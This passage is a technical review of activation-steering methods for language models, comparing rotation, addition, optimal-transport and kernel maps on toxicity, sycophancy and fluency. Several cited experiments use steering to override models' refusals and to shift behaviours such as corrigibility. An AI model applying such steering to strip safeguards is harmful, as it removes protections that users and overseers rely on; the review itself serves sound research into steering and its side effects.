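Scaled rotation gives the clearest measurements, because it holds direction fixed while varying the length from 10 percent below the original to 20 percent above it. In the table, a perplexity ratio of 2 means steering doubled perplexity. The target effect is the average improvement on the four datasets, in percentage points.

| Alignment | Perplexity ratio, 10% shorter | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Target effect, 10% shorter | Target effect, same length | Target effect, 20% longer |
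|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The paper's main result, in the last row, is that making the activation 20 percent longer at an alignment of 0.7 cut perplexity in every run, by a factor of about 1.8. The longer activations also had a larger target effect.

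But no developer would choose an alignment of 0.7, because even with the longer activation, perplexity was more than 80 times its normal level and the target effect was smaller than at 0.3. Raising the alignment from 0.3 to 0.5 at the original length increased the target effect by less than 1 point and multiplied perplexity by almost 5. The best trade-off in the table is therefore probably near 0.3, where the target effect was 6.0 points at both lengths and the perplexity ratios were 1.71 and 1.69. This is close to a matched-effect comparison, and the perplexities differ by about 1 percent.

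At an alignment of 0.1, the shorter activation had a slightly larger target effect and slightly lower perplexity than the 20 percent longer one. Rotation therefore has a small advantage over lengthening when steering is very weak, though adding a steering vector would barely lengthen activations at that alignment.

Length may matter more in large models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the longer activation lowered the perplexity ratio from 1.96 to 1.78 at an alignment of 0.3, and from 453 to 282 at 0.7. Values that high in one model can dominate an average across seven, so the exact averages in the last row mean little. The counts of which length did best are more reliable, although they add up to 70 runs at each alignment, not the 56 that the paper's design implies.

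### Why a longer activation might do less damage

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that an activation's length partly determines how much information it can hold. If so, strong steering at a fixed length uses much of the vector for the concept and leaves less room for the context the model needs to write coherently. A longer activation would have room for both. Their experiments don't test this directly.

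One difficulty is that lengthening an activation doesn't change the balance between the concept and everything else. At an alignment of 0.7, the concept component is 0.98 times as long as the rest of the vector, whatever the total length. Because the next component normalizes its input, length can only matter when the model adds that component's update to the activation. If lengthening multiplies h by β, then

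βh + update = β (h + update / β)

The same reasoning applies at each later layer, because normalization removes the factor β again. Making an activation 20 percent longer therefore has the same effect on the output as leaving its length unchanged and shrinking every later update to it by a sixth.

This equivalence suggests a more specific explanation. At high alignments, later layers compute their updates from badly distorted inputs, so the updates may do more harm than good, and in that case weakening them would help. At an alignment of 0.1, the inputs are nearly normal and the updates are useful, so weakening them should do a little harm. The perplexities in the table fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure whether the later updates were harmful.

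By the same argument, length should matter less when fewer layers remain after the edit. It shouldn't matter at all after the final layer, because no more updates follow and the model normalizes the activation before choosing a token. Aparin and Gaintseva steered with about a quarter of the layers remaining, so the effect could be larger or smaller at other layers.

The results also suggest that the smallest edit isn't always the safest. In the example with a target alignment of 0.7, keeping the original length moves the activation 6.6 units and lengthening it by 20 percent moves it 7.5, but the longer version did less damage in the experiments.

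Changes to the rest of the activation clearly matter. In a further test, the researchers held alignment and length fixed and turned the rest of the activation 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) away from its original direction. Perplexity rose by about 22 percent on average, and it rose most when they turned the rest of the activation toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

### Choosing a gentler point at the same alignment

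Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for a way to adjust the remainder that reduces damage instead. Their method, COAST, also fixes both the length and the target alignment. Among all the activations that satisfy those two conditions, it looks for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

Here Σ measures how large ordinary activations tend to be along each direction, based on 100,000 tokens of web text. If their average squared component is 4 along one direction and 1 along another, the penalty for moving one unit is four times as large along the first. When the penalty is the same in every direction, the best solution is spherical interpolation, which rotates the activation along the shortest arc toward the concept direction. COAST starts from that solution and takes one step to reduce the penalty.

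The researchers compared COAST with spherical interpolation, Angular Steering and mean-difference addition at overriding refusals in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. COAST lost little accuracy on six short benchmarks. At equal success rates, its accuracy was up to 20 percent higher than addition's, which at first sight favors keeping activation length fixed.

Most of COAST's advantage over addition probably didn't come from its cost formula. Averaged over all strengths, COAST and spherical interpolation differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in success and 0.4 points in accuracy. Both methods preserve length, but they also share a rule for setting strength that addition didn't have: a token's new alignment is the size of its existing alignment multiplied by the cosine of a chosen angle. A token with an alignment of 0.1 can therefore only end up between −0.1 and 0.1, a turn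 of at most about 11 degrees.

Addition used its own scale, from −10 to 10, and added the same vector to every token at a given location. The comparison is therefore between small edits that adapt to each token and uniform edits that could be much larger. To isolate the effect of keeping length fixed, Nguyen and colleagues would have needed to run addition with the same target alignment for each token.

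Angular Steering also preserves length, but it steered much less effectively. In Gemma 2 9B it did little damage but overrode fewer than 10 percent of refusals. Dang and Ngo reported 67 percent for its adaptive version in the same model at the best angle. Since one fixed-length method steered well and another hardly steered at all, preserving length can't explain which methods succeeded.

A better reason to expect length to matter here is where the edit is made. Nguyen and colleagues edited activations just after each normalization step, as the original Angular Steering method does, so nothing rescales a lengthened vector before the next component uses it. Attention compares tokens by multiplying values computed from each one. If every input is 20 percent longer, the scores are roughly 44 percent larger (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), which makes the model concentrate more on a few tokens. Aparin and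 Gaintseva edited the residual stream before normalization, which prevents this. Their finding that extra length is harmless, or even helpful, may not apply to edits made after normalization.

The paper also reports that its cost measure predicts lost accuracy in Qwen 2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the researchers got these correlations by varying the steering strength, and almost any measure of an edit's size would rise as stronger steering lowered accuracy.

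### Steady control over sycophancy

Another claim for rotation is that an angle is easier to control than an additive strength. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether three models became steadily more honest, and less willing to agree with a user's mistaken answer, as they turned up a single setting. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if honesty rises at every step. Angular Steering averaged −0.29 and addition −0.12, so neither gave steady control by this measure.

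The result for Angular Steering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect of even a perfectly predictable method could have a correlation near zero with the raw angle. The researchers tested angles from −90 to 150 degrees, with the sycophantic direction at 0. The push toward sycophancy depends on the cosine of the angle, so it should be strongest near 0 and weaken on both sides, with −60 and 60 degrees pushing equally hard.

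Gemma 2 9B's results follow this pattern. As the angle increased from 30 to 150 degrees, its honesty rate rose from 4.9 to 34.1 percent on one dataset, from 47.4 to 72.4 percent on another, and from 10.0 to 25.7 percent on the third. The rate rose at every step except one, where it stayed the same. The effects were smaller and less regular in Llama and Qwen, but Qwen barely responded to addition on the first dataset either.

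The row for 0 degrees also looks wrong. The paper's formula should make the push toward sycophancy strongest at that angle, but Gemma's results match the unsteered model's exactly on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues may have treated 0 degrees as no steering. Including that row would make an otherwise smooth curve look erratic, since Gemma's honesty rate on the first dataset was 3.7 percent at −30 degrees, 39.0 percent at 0 and 4.9 percent at 30.

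The sweep also stopped before 180 degrees, the angle that points directly away from sycophancy. That may be why Angular Steering raised honesty by only 2.2 points on average at its best angle, compared with 8.2 for addition. It raised sycophancy slightly more than addition did, by 13.2 points compared with 11.4.

The researchers didn't match the strengths of the two methods or measure fluency. The closest they came to measuring fluency was recording answers that matched neither the honest option nor the user's. When they used addition at its highest strength to increase sycophancy, 54 percent of Gemma's answers on one dataset matched neither, while Angular Steering produced no such answers on that dataset at any angle. But addition at strengths up to 120 also produced none or almost none, so this mainly shows that the highest strength was too high.

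Steady control doesn't require a fixed activation length. Chen and colleagues' own method achieved a correlation of 0.92 while changing the length substantially. It subtracts a fixed average from the activation, then multiplies the part in a sycophancy-related subspace by β² and the rest by β. At β = 1.5, the part in the subspace becomes 2.25 times as long and the rest becomes 1.5 times as long.

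It is less clear whether this harms the output. In one probability problem about playing cards, the Llama model at β = 1.8 wrote readable steps and chose the right option, but only because it halved both the number of winning hands and the total number of hands. Multiple-choice scoring would still mark this answer as correct.

### What remains of the case for fixed length

The earlier results favoring rotation conflict less with Aparin and Gaintseva's than they seem to. You et al. found that ungated rotation was more accurate than addition on multiple-choice questions when both methods reduced effective rank by the same amount. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that rotation could have a large target effect at moderate alignments. But matched addition had similar effects on average, so rotation's advantage may come from adjusting the edit to each token, which addition can also do.

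Dang and Ngo argue that keeping activation length fixed is essential, but both formulas they compared keep it fixed, so their comparison doesn't test that claim. The ungated test in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* counts against their view, because Spherical Steering, which keeps length fixed, damaged math ability more than addition did at a similar truthfulness score.

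Some researchers restore an activation's original length after adding a steering vector, as a precaution. *A Coin Flip Per Token* does this as one of several safeguards and reports a "consistent and sizeable benefit" from using them together, so the result doesn't show whether restoring the length helped. Aparin and Gaintseva tested it on its own and found that it made little difference.

Their study also has limits. They steered at one layer per model, used one random seed with two splits of the data, and tested only mean-difference directions. Two of the four datasets concern sentiment. They measured damage on Wikipedia text and multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed errors in long answers. They also matched the edits on alignment, but this is less of a problem when comparing the same direction at different lengths, because the target effects were similar.

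A more decisive experiment would give activations the same direction at several lengths, from perhaps 20 percent below the original to 40 percent above it. Researchers would repeat this at early, middle and late layers, before and after normalization. At each length they would adjust the angle until the model's written answers showed the same target effect, then measure fluency, factual errors and performance on long tasks. Most of the tests should use moderate steering strengths, since developers would use those in practice.

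If keeping length fixed protects fluency, damage should be lowest near the original length, including at moderate steering strengths. If length matters mainly because a longer activation weakens the updates from later layers, changing the length of the residual stream should matter less the closer the edit is to the final layer. Extra length might still do harm in edits made after normalization. That would justify keeping length fixed in methods like Angular Steering, but not in edits to the residual stream itself, which come before normalization.

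## Whether matching more than the mean helps at equal effect

If the source and target activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, adding the difference in means is already the best possible transport map. A more elaborate map can match the target better only where the two distributions differ in shape. They usually do, but the mismatch doesn't necessarily harm the output. In the tests that come closest to holding the target effect equal, correcting the mismatch has mostly helped little, and the clearest gains may have another cause.

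### How much a shift leaves unmatched

Abdullaev and colleagues give the formula for the transport distance between two Gaussians. For a single coordinate it reduces to

distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)²

In the earlier example, the source had a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, and the target had a mean of 5 and a spread of 2. The squared distance between them is 3² + 1² = 10. Shifting every value by 3 removes 9 of those 10 units, so an affine map can remove only 1 more. With many coordinates, the second term also includes differences in correlation, so a shift may leave more unmatched.

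At the other extreme, two distributions can have different shapes but the same mean, so the mean difference is zero and adding it does nothing at any strength. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Kernelized Activation Steering* to argue for more flexible edits. In their example, source activations lie between two groups of target activations, and a single shift can't move each one to the nearer group. Toxicity, the behavior researchers have tested most, doesn't fit this case, because addition alone removes most of it.

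### Rescaling each coordinate

Rodríguez and colleagues found that Linear-AcT, which rescales each coordinate, reduced toxicity about as much as Mean-AcT, which only shifts it. Two other groups have since tested both methods: Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, and Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Each pair of numbers in the table lists Mean-AcT first.

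| Study | Model | Toxic without steering (%) | Toxic with steering (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Vu and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 4.17 | 0.68 / 1.00 | 14.92 / 14.98 | 51.8 / 51.5 |
| | Llama3-8B | 5.80 | 1.21 / 1.68 | 9.83 / 9.48 | 64.2 / 64.5 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 8.70 / 8.77 | 54.6 / 54.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 7.92 / 7.46 | 66.1 / 67.0 |
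| | Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 / 0.78 | 10.03 / 8.94 | 78.5 / 79.0 |

The perplexities come from Wikipedia text in the first study and from generated text in the second. In Gemma, the plain shift was slightly better than Linear-AcT on all three measures in both studies. In Llama, it left less toxicity than Linear-AcT but raised perplexity more, so a weaker shift might have matched it on both measures. Most of these differences are small. When Nguyen, Vu and colleagues fitted each layer's map without accounting for the edits to earlier layers, Linear-AcT left less toxicity than the plain shift in Gemma.

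Qwen is the exception. Linear-AcT cut its toxicity by about three-quarters, while the plain shift did nothing useful. This is the clearest result in favor of rescaling, but the shift's complete failure is suspicious because ActAdd, which also adds a constant vector, cut toxicity to 0.16 percent in the same model, although MMLU accuracy fell to 61 percent. PID-AcT, a variant of Mean-AcT that also adds the mean differences from earlier layers, failed as badly as Mean-AcT. The researchers may have applied both methods at unsuitable layers in this model, or its activations may need rescaling. In a larger Qwen model (32 billion parameters), Linear-AcT lowered toxicity only from 3.72 to 3.14 percent.

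The truthfulness results in the same study don't help answer this question. Linear-AcT has identical scores for truthfulness and informativeness in Gemma and Llama, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.

### Why the clusters average out to the mean difference

CHaRS instead tries to capture shape by moving clusters of activations separately. Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that this changes less than it seems to.

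Let pᵢ be the share of source activations in cluster i, and aᵢ the cluster's center. Let qⱼ and bⱼ be the share and center of target cluster j. The transport plan sends an amount Pᵢⱼ from source cluster i to target cluster j, so that each source cluster sends out exactly its share and each target cluster receives exactly its share. The displacement of source cluster i runs from its center to the average of the places the plan sends it:

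Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − aᵢ

Now average the displacements, weighting each by its cluster's share. Multiplying by pᵢ cancels the 1/pᵢ, which gives

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ

Each target cluster receives its share qⱼ, so the first term is Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ, the mean of all the target activations. The second term is the mean of all the source activations. The weighted average displacement therefore equals the mean difference for every plan.

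Suppose the source clusters lie at 0 and 4, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the target clusters lie at 2 and 6, with equal shares. The plan with the least movement sends two-thirds of the first cluster to 2 and the rest to 6, and sends all of the second cluster to 6. The first cluster moves 3.33 on average and the second moves 2, so the weighted average is 0.75 × 3.33 + 0.25 × 2 = 3. This equals the difference between the source mean of 1 and the target mean of 4. A "blurred" plan that splits each source cluster evenly between the targets gives average displacements of 4 and 0, and their weighted average is also 3.

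The plan can matter only through routing, the rule that decides how much of each displacement a token receives. If wᵢ is the weight a token gives to cluster i, its push differs from the mean difference by

push − mean difference = Σᵢ (wᵢ − pᵢ)Dᵢ

A token whose weights equal the cluster shares gets a push equal to the mean difference. In the example, a token with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a push of 3.2.

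### CHaRS at its default settings

Makarov took the toxicity settings from the code released with CHaRS. This code clusters the average activation of each text into four groups, then applies the resulting map to individual tokens. The four cluster centers lie close together and far from any single token's activation, so each token is about equally far from all four. The weights a token gives the clusters therefore stay near each cluster's share of the texts. In Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, the average push was within 3 percent of the mean difference.

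The two methods' similar pushes produced similar outputs. When Makarov steered a single layer at a strength of 2, CHaRS and addition produced identical continuations for about half the prompts. He then used the original code to steer every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT in eight tests, which measured toxicity and perplexity in both models at two strengths. He counted the methods as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay within 10 percent for toxicity or 2 percent for perplexity. The methods were equivalent by this standard in all eight tests.

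Makarov's test includes the comparison with a plain shift that the CHaRS toxicity results lacked. It covers only part of the original claim, because he didn't test Llama or Qwen, where CHaRS had its larger leads over Linear-AcT. He also fitted each method only once. Steering every layer of Gemma raised perplexity on human-written text by 24 to 26 percent, far more than earlier papers had reported on Wikipedia text, so his setup may differ from theirs in some important way.

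The equivalence also depends on averaging activations over each text. When Makarov fitted CHaRS to the last token of each comment instead, it left 34 percent less toxicity than addition in Granite at a strength of 3, but there was no significant difference in Gemma. The CHaRS tests on refusal used last-token activations, so the equivalence he found may not apply to them.

### A map that treats tokens differently

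Makarov used the identity to design a map that could differ from addition. This "selective" map has 32 clusters, fitted to individual tokens, and moves each token mainly along the displacements of its nearest clusters. Its settings allow one nearby cluster to be weighted up to about 22,000 times as heavily as another, compared with at most 2.7 times under the default settings.

He steered the middle layer of each model and generated continuations of 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. He scored each continuation's toxicity with a classifier called toxic-bert and measured its perplexity with another language model. To compare the methods at equal toxicity, he ran addition at strengths up to 6, traced how its perplexity changed as toxicity fell, and read off addition's perplexity at the toxicity each clustered map had reached.

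All figures in the table are relative to addition, so negative numbers favor the clustered map.

| Map | Strength | Gemma: toxicity at equal strength | Gemma: perplexity at equal toxicity | Granite: toxicity at equal strength | Granite: perplexity at equal toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | 3 | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective | 2 | −16% | −3.4% | −29% | −7.2% |
| Selective | 3 | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
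| Selective, 4 clusters | 3 | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant | 2 | −22% | −1.8% | −14% | −2.2% |
| Nearly constant | 3 | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

At a strength of 3, the selective map left 39 percent less toxicity than addition in Gemma and 61 percent less in Granite. Part of that came from steering harder, because its output was also somewhat less fluent at equal strength. But addition needed strengths of about 3.7 and 4.4 to reach the same toxicity, where its perplexity was higher than the selective map's. The selective map therefore still has an advantage at matched toxicity, but a much smaller one than the comparison at equal strength suggests. The toxicity advantage held in 27 of 28 further checks with other layers, other random seeds and compressed versions of the models.

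These gains appeared only with strong steering. In transport theory, the recommended strength is 1, which moves each cluster exactly to its destination. At that strength, the selective map left only 4 and 6 percent less toxicity than addition, and neither difference was statistically significant. Strengths of 2 and 3 push activations well past the target, so the gains there probably didn't come from matching the target distribution more closely.

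The map also isn't selective in the way its name implies. It pushed words typical of toxic comments only 1 to 6 percent harder along the mean difference than addition, and function words and punctuation 11 to 17 percent less. It also moved each token in its own direction perpendicular to the mean difference, by about a third of that difference's length. Makarov didn't test which of these changes reduced toxicity.

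### Could one better vector do the same?

The "nearly constant" map in the table uses the same clusters and plan, but it spreads each token's weight about evenly over the clusters and ignores their sizes, so almost every token gets the same push. In the two-cluster example, every token would get the plain average of 3.33 and 2, which is 2.67 instead of 3. The result is close to adding a single vector that differs slightly from the mean difference.

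This map also left about 30 percent less toxicity than addition at a strength of 3, so a method can beat the mean difference without treating tokens differently. In Gemma, much of the gain may come from a stronger push, because the vector reaches 10 percent further along the mean difference. Judging by how quickly toxicity fell as Makarov strengthened addition, that extra length would cut toxicity by roughly a fifth. The map's perplexity at equal toxicity was only 2 percent lower than addition's, which isn't statistically significant. In Granite, the vector may also point in a better direction, because the extra length was only 4 percent, which would explain less than a third of the reduction in toxicity, and the improvement in perplexity was significant.

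The selective map did better than the nearly constant one in some respects. It left less toxicity in Granite at a strength of 3 and was more fluent in Gemma at equal toxicity. But the two maps differ in how sharply they route tokens and whether they account for cluster size, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to treating tokens differently from one another.

### How a blurred plan destroys the text

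CHaRS uses a regularizer to make the transport plan smoother and easier to compute. When the regularizer is strong, the plan sends every source cluster to nearly the same point, the target mean. This hardly matters at the default settings because routing discards most of the differences between displacements. When Makarov gave the selective map the same strong regularizer, its output deteriorated at a strength of 2 and collapsed into repeated fragments at 3.

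At a strength of 3, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53 in Gemma and 0.63 in Granite, compared with about 0.9 for addition. In Gemma, perplexity improved from 7.0 to 6.5 even as the text got worse. Toxicity scores were also misleading, because broken text tends to score as less toxic. In Granite at a strength of 2, the blurred plan appeared to leave 36 percent less toxicity than the sharp one.

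The geometry suggests why strong steering is so destructive here. If the target mean is m and every token follows its own cluster exactly, a cluster center a moves to

a + α(m − a) = (1 − α)a + αm

The differences between clusters are multiplied by 1 − α, so they vanish at a strength of 1, reverse at 2, and reverse and double at 3. In the example, a strength of 3 would move the cluster at 0 to 12 and leave the one at 4 where it was. Real routing is softer, so the distortion would be weaker. Makarov offers a similar explanation, based on the large sideways pushes that the blurred plan produces, but hasn't tested it.

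### Does the advantage depend on the classifier?

Makarov fitted his maps to comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which was also used to train toxic-bert. The maps may therefore have learned to remove what this particular classifier detects. He rescored the output with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written, often implicit hate speech. The table gives the selective map's average score relative to addition's at equal strength.

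| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive language | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

In Granite, every difference is statistically significant. In Gemma, the advantage on the offensive-language classifier is significant only at a strength of 3, and the ToxiGen results could be due to chance at both strengths. Makarov suspects that the map mainly removes profanity and slurs, which also fill the clusters with the longest displacements.

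The choice of classifier affects the matching as well. Matching toxicity with a commercial model called JEV reduced the selective map's perplexity advantage at a strength of 3 from 7.2 to 4.8 percent in Gemma and from 12.5 to 6.4 percent in Granite. The map still had an advantage under all four classifiers.

Makarov tested only toxicity, on two base models with about 2 billion parameters each. Continuations were at most 50 tokens long and were generated by always taking the most likely next token, which encourages loops. He chose his settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts he used for the final results. He measured perplexity, repetition and relevance but not knowledge or reasoning, and nobody rated the text by hand.

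### A kernel method from the CHaRS authors

The CHaRS authors don't appear to have replied to Makarov. Two of them helped write *Kernelized Activation Steering*, which he cites, and it includes comparisons of CHaRS with tuned addition. It also proposes another method, which scores an activation x by how similar it is to the target examples bⱼ and how different from the source examples aᵢ:

score(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ)

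The kernel k measures similarity. The method moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest. If k is the dot product, that direction is always the mean difference, and the method is the same as adding a steering vector. With a kernel that favors nearby examples, each target example pulls x toward it and each source example pushes x away, so the direction depends on where x starts.

The main test used multiple-choice questions about six behaviors, with a system prompt that discouraged the behavior. For every method, the researchers tuned the layer and strength on 50 questions per behavior, using only the probability of the target answer, and tested on 50 others. They then measured average accuracy on five short benchmarks.

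| Model | Edit | Target answer (%) | Benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 21.8 | 71.7 |
| | Addition | 80.5 | 59.0 |
| | CHaRS | 84.4 | 59.7 |
| | Best kernel for each behavior | 83.9 | 56.5 |
| | Direction-only kernel | 82.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| | Addition | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| | CHaRS | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| | Best kernel for each behavior | 81.3 | 62.3 |
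| | Direction-only kernel | 81.1 | 61.2 |

CHaRS did slightly better than addition in Gemma and slightly worse in Mistral. Its advantage in Gemma came entirely from one behavior, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). On the other five behaviors, it did slightly worse than addition on average.

The kernel method's results in Mistral are the best evidence for a more elaborate edit. The method raised the target answer's probability by 15 points more than addition did and preserved more benchmark accuracy, so the comparison doesn't depend on matching the size of their effects. In Gemma, choosing the best kernel for each behavior gave a larger target effect than addition but lower accuracy. A kernel that compares only the directions of activations beat addition on both measures in both models, though it was one of five the researchers tried. Its small steps barely change an activation's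 length, so it is close to a rotation that adapts to each token.

These results come from single-letter answers, and the kernel method had more settings to search. In a separate test on Gemma that searched only two layers, addition averaged 44 percent and the kernel method 49. Searching every layer raised addition to 81 percent, a much larger gain than the 5-point difference between the methods.

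The same paper compares the methods at overriding refusals, with settings chosen to keep perplexity within 5 percent of normal on validation examples. CHaRS succeeded on about one more prompt in 100 than addition in each of three models, so their side effects can be compared fairly. Average benchmark accuracy was about 5 points higher with CHaRS in Gemma, 2 in Qwen and 1 in Llama. But its perplexity on the test examples was 18 percent higher than addition's in Qwen and 27 percent higher in Llama, which is surprising given the 5 percent limit. The kernel method was ahead of addition by 10 points in Gemma and 5 in Qwen, with slightly lower perplexity, and tied with it in Llama.

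One further experiment casts doubt on whether distribution matching explains the kernel method's advantage. The researchers fitted addition and the kernel method to one pair of prompts at a time, for ten pairs. In Gemma and Qwen, the kernel method succeeded about as often as addition and raised perplexity less. A single pair contains no information about the spread or clusters of either distribution, so the advantage must come from something else, perhaps from adjusting the shift to each activation.

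### Experiments that would settle it

The most useful control for Makarov's result would be a single vector equal to the selective map's average push, tested at several strengths. If it matched the selective map on toxicity and fluency, the benefit would come from a better direction, and the clusters would only be an indirect way to find it. If it did worse, researchers could shuffle the pushes so that each token received another token's push. A drop in performance would show that the match between token and push matters.

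To test whether optimal transport is necessary, researchers could keep the clusters and routing but pair the clusters at random while preserving each cluster's share. This leaves the weighted average displacement unchanged, by Makarov's identity. Another simple alternative would be to use a separate mean difference within each token cluster. Researchers should also vary routing sharpness and cluster-size weighting separately, because the selective and nearly constant maps differ in both.

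A test of rescaling should instead run Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT at the same layers over a range of strengths, in Qwen as well as Gemma and Llama, and compare their side effects at equal toxicity. If matching the spread protects the output, Linear-AcT's advantage should be largest where the source and target spreads differ most.

All of these tests should use new prompts, longer outputs and larger chat models, with people rating some of the text. They should also include a behavior whose source and target activations have similar means but distributions with clearly different shapes. Addition would probably be weakest there, so any benefit from a map that matches more than the mean would be easiest to see.
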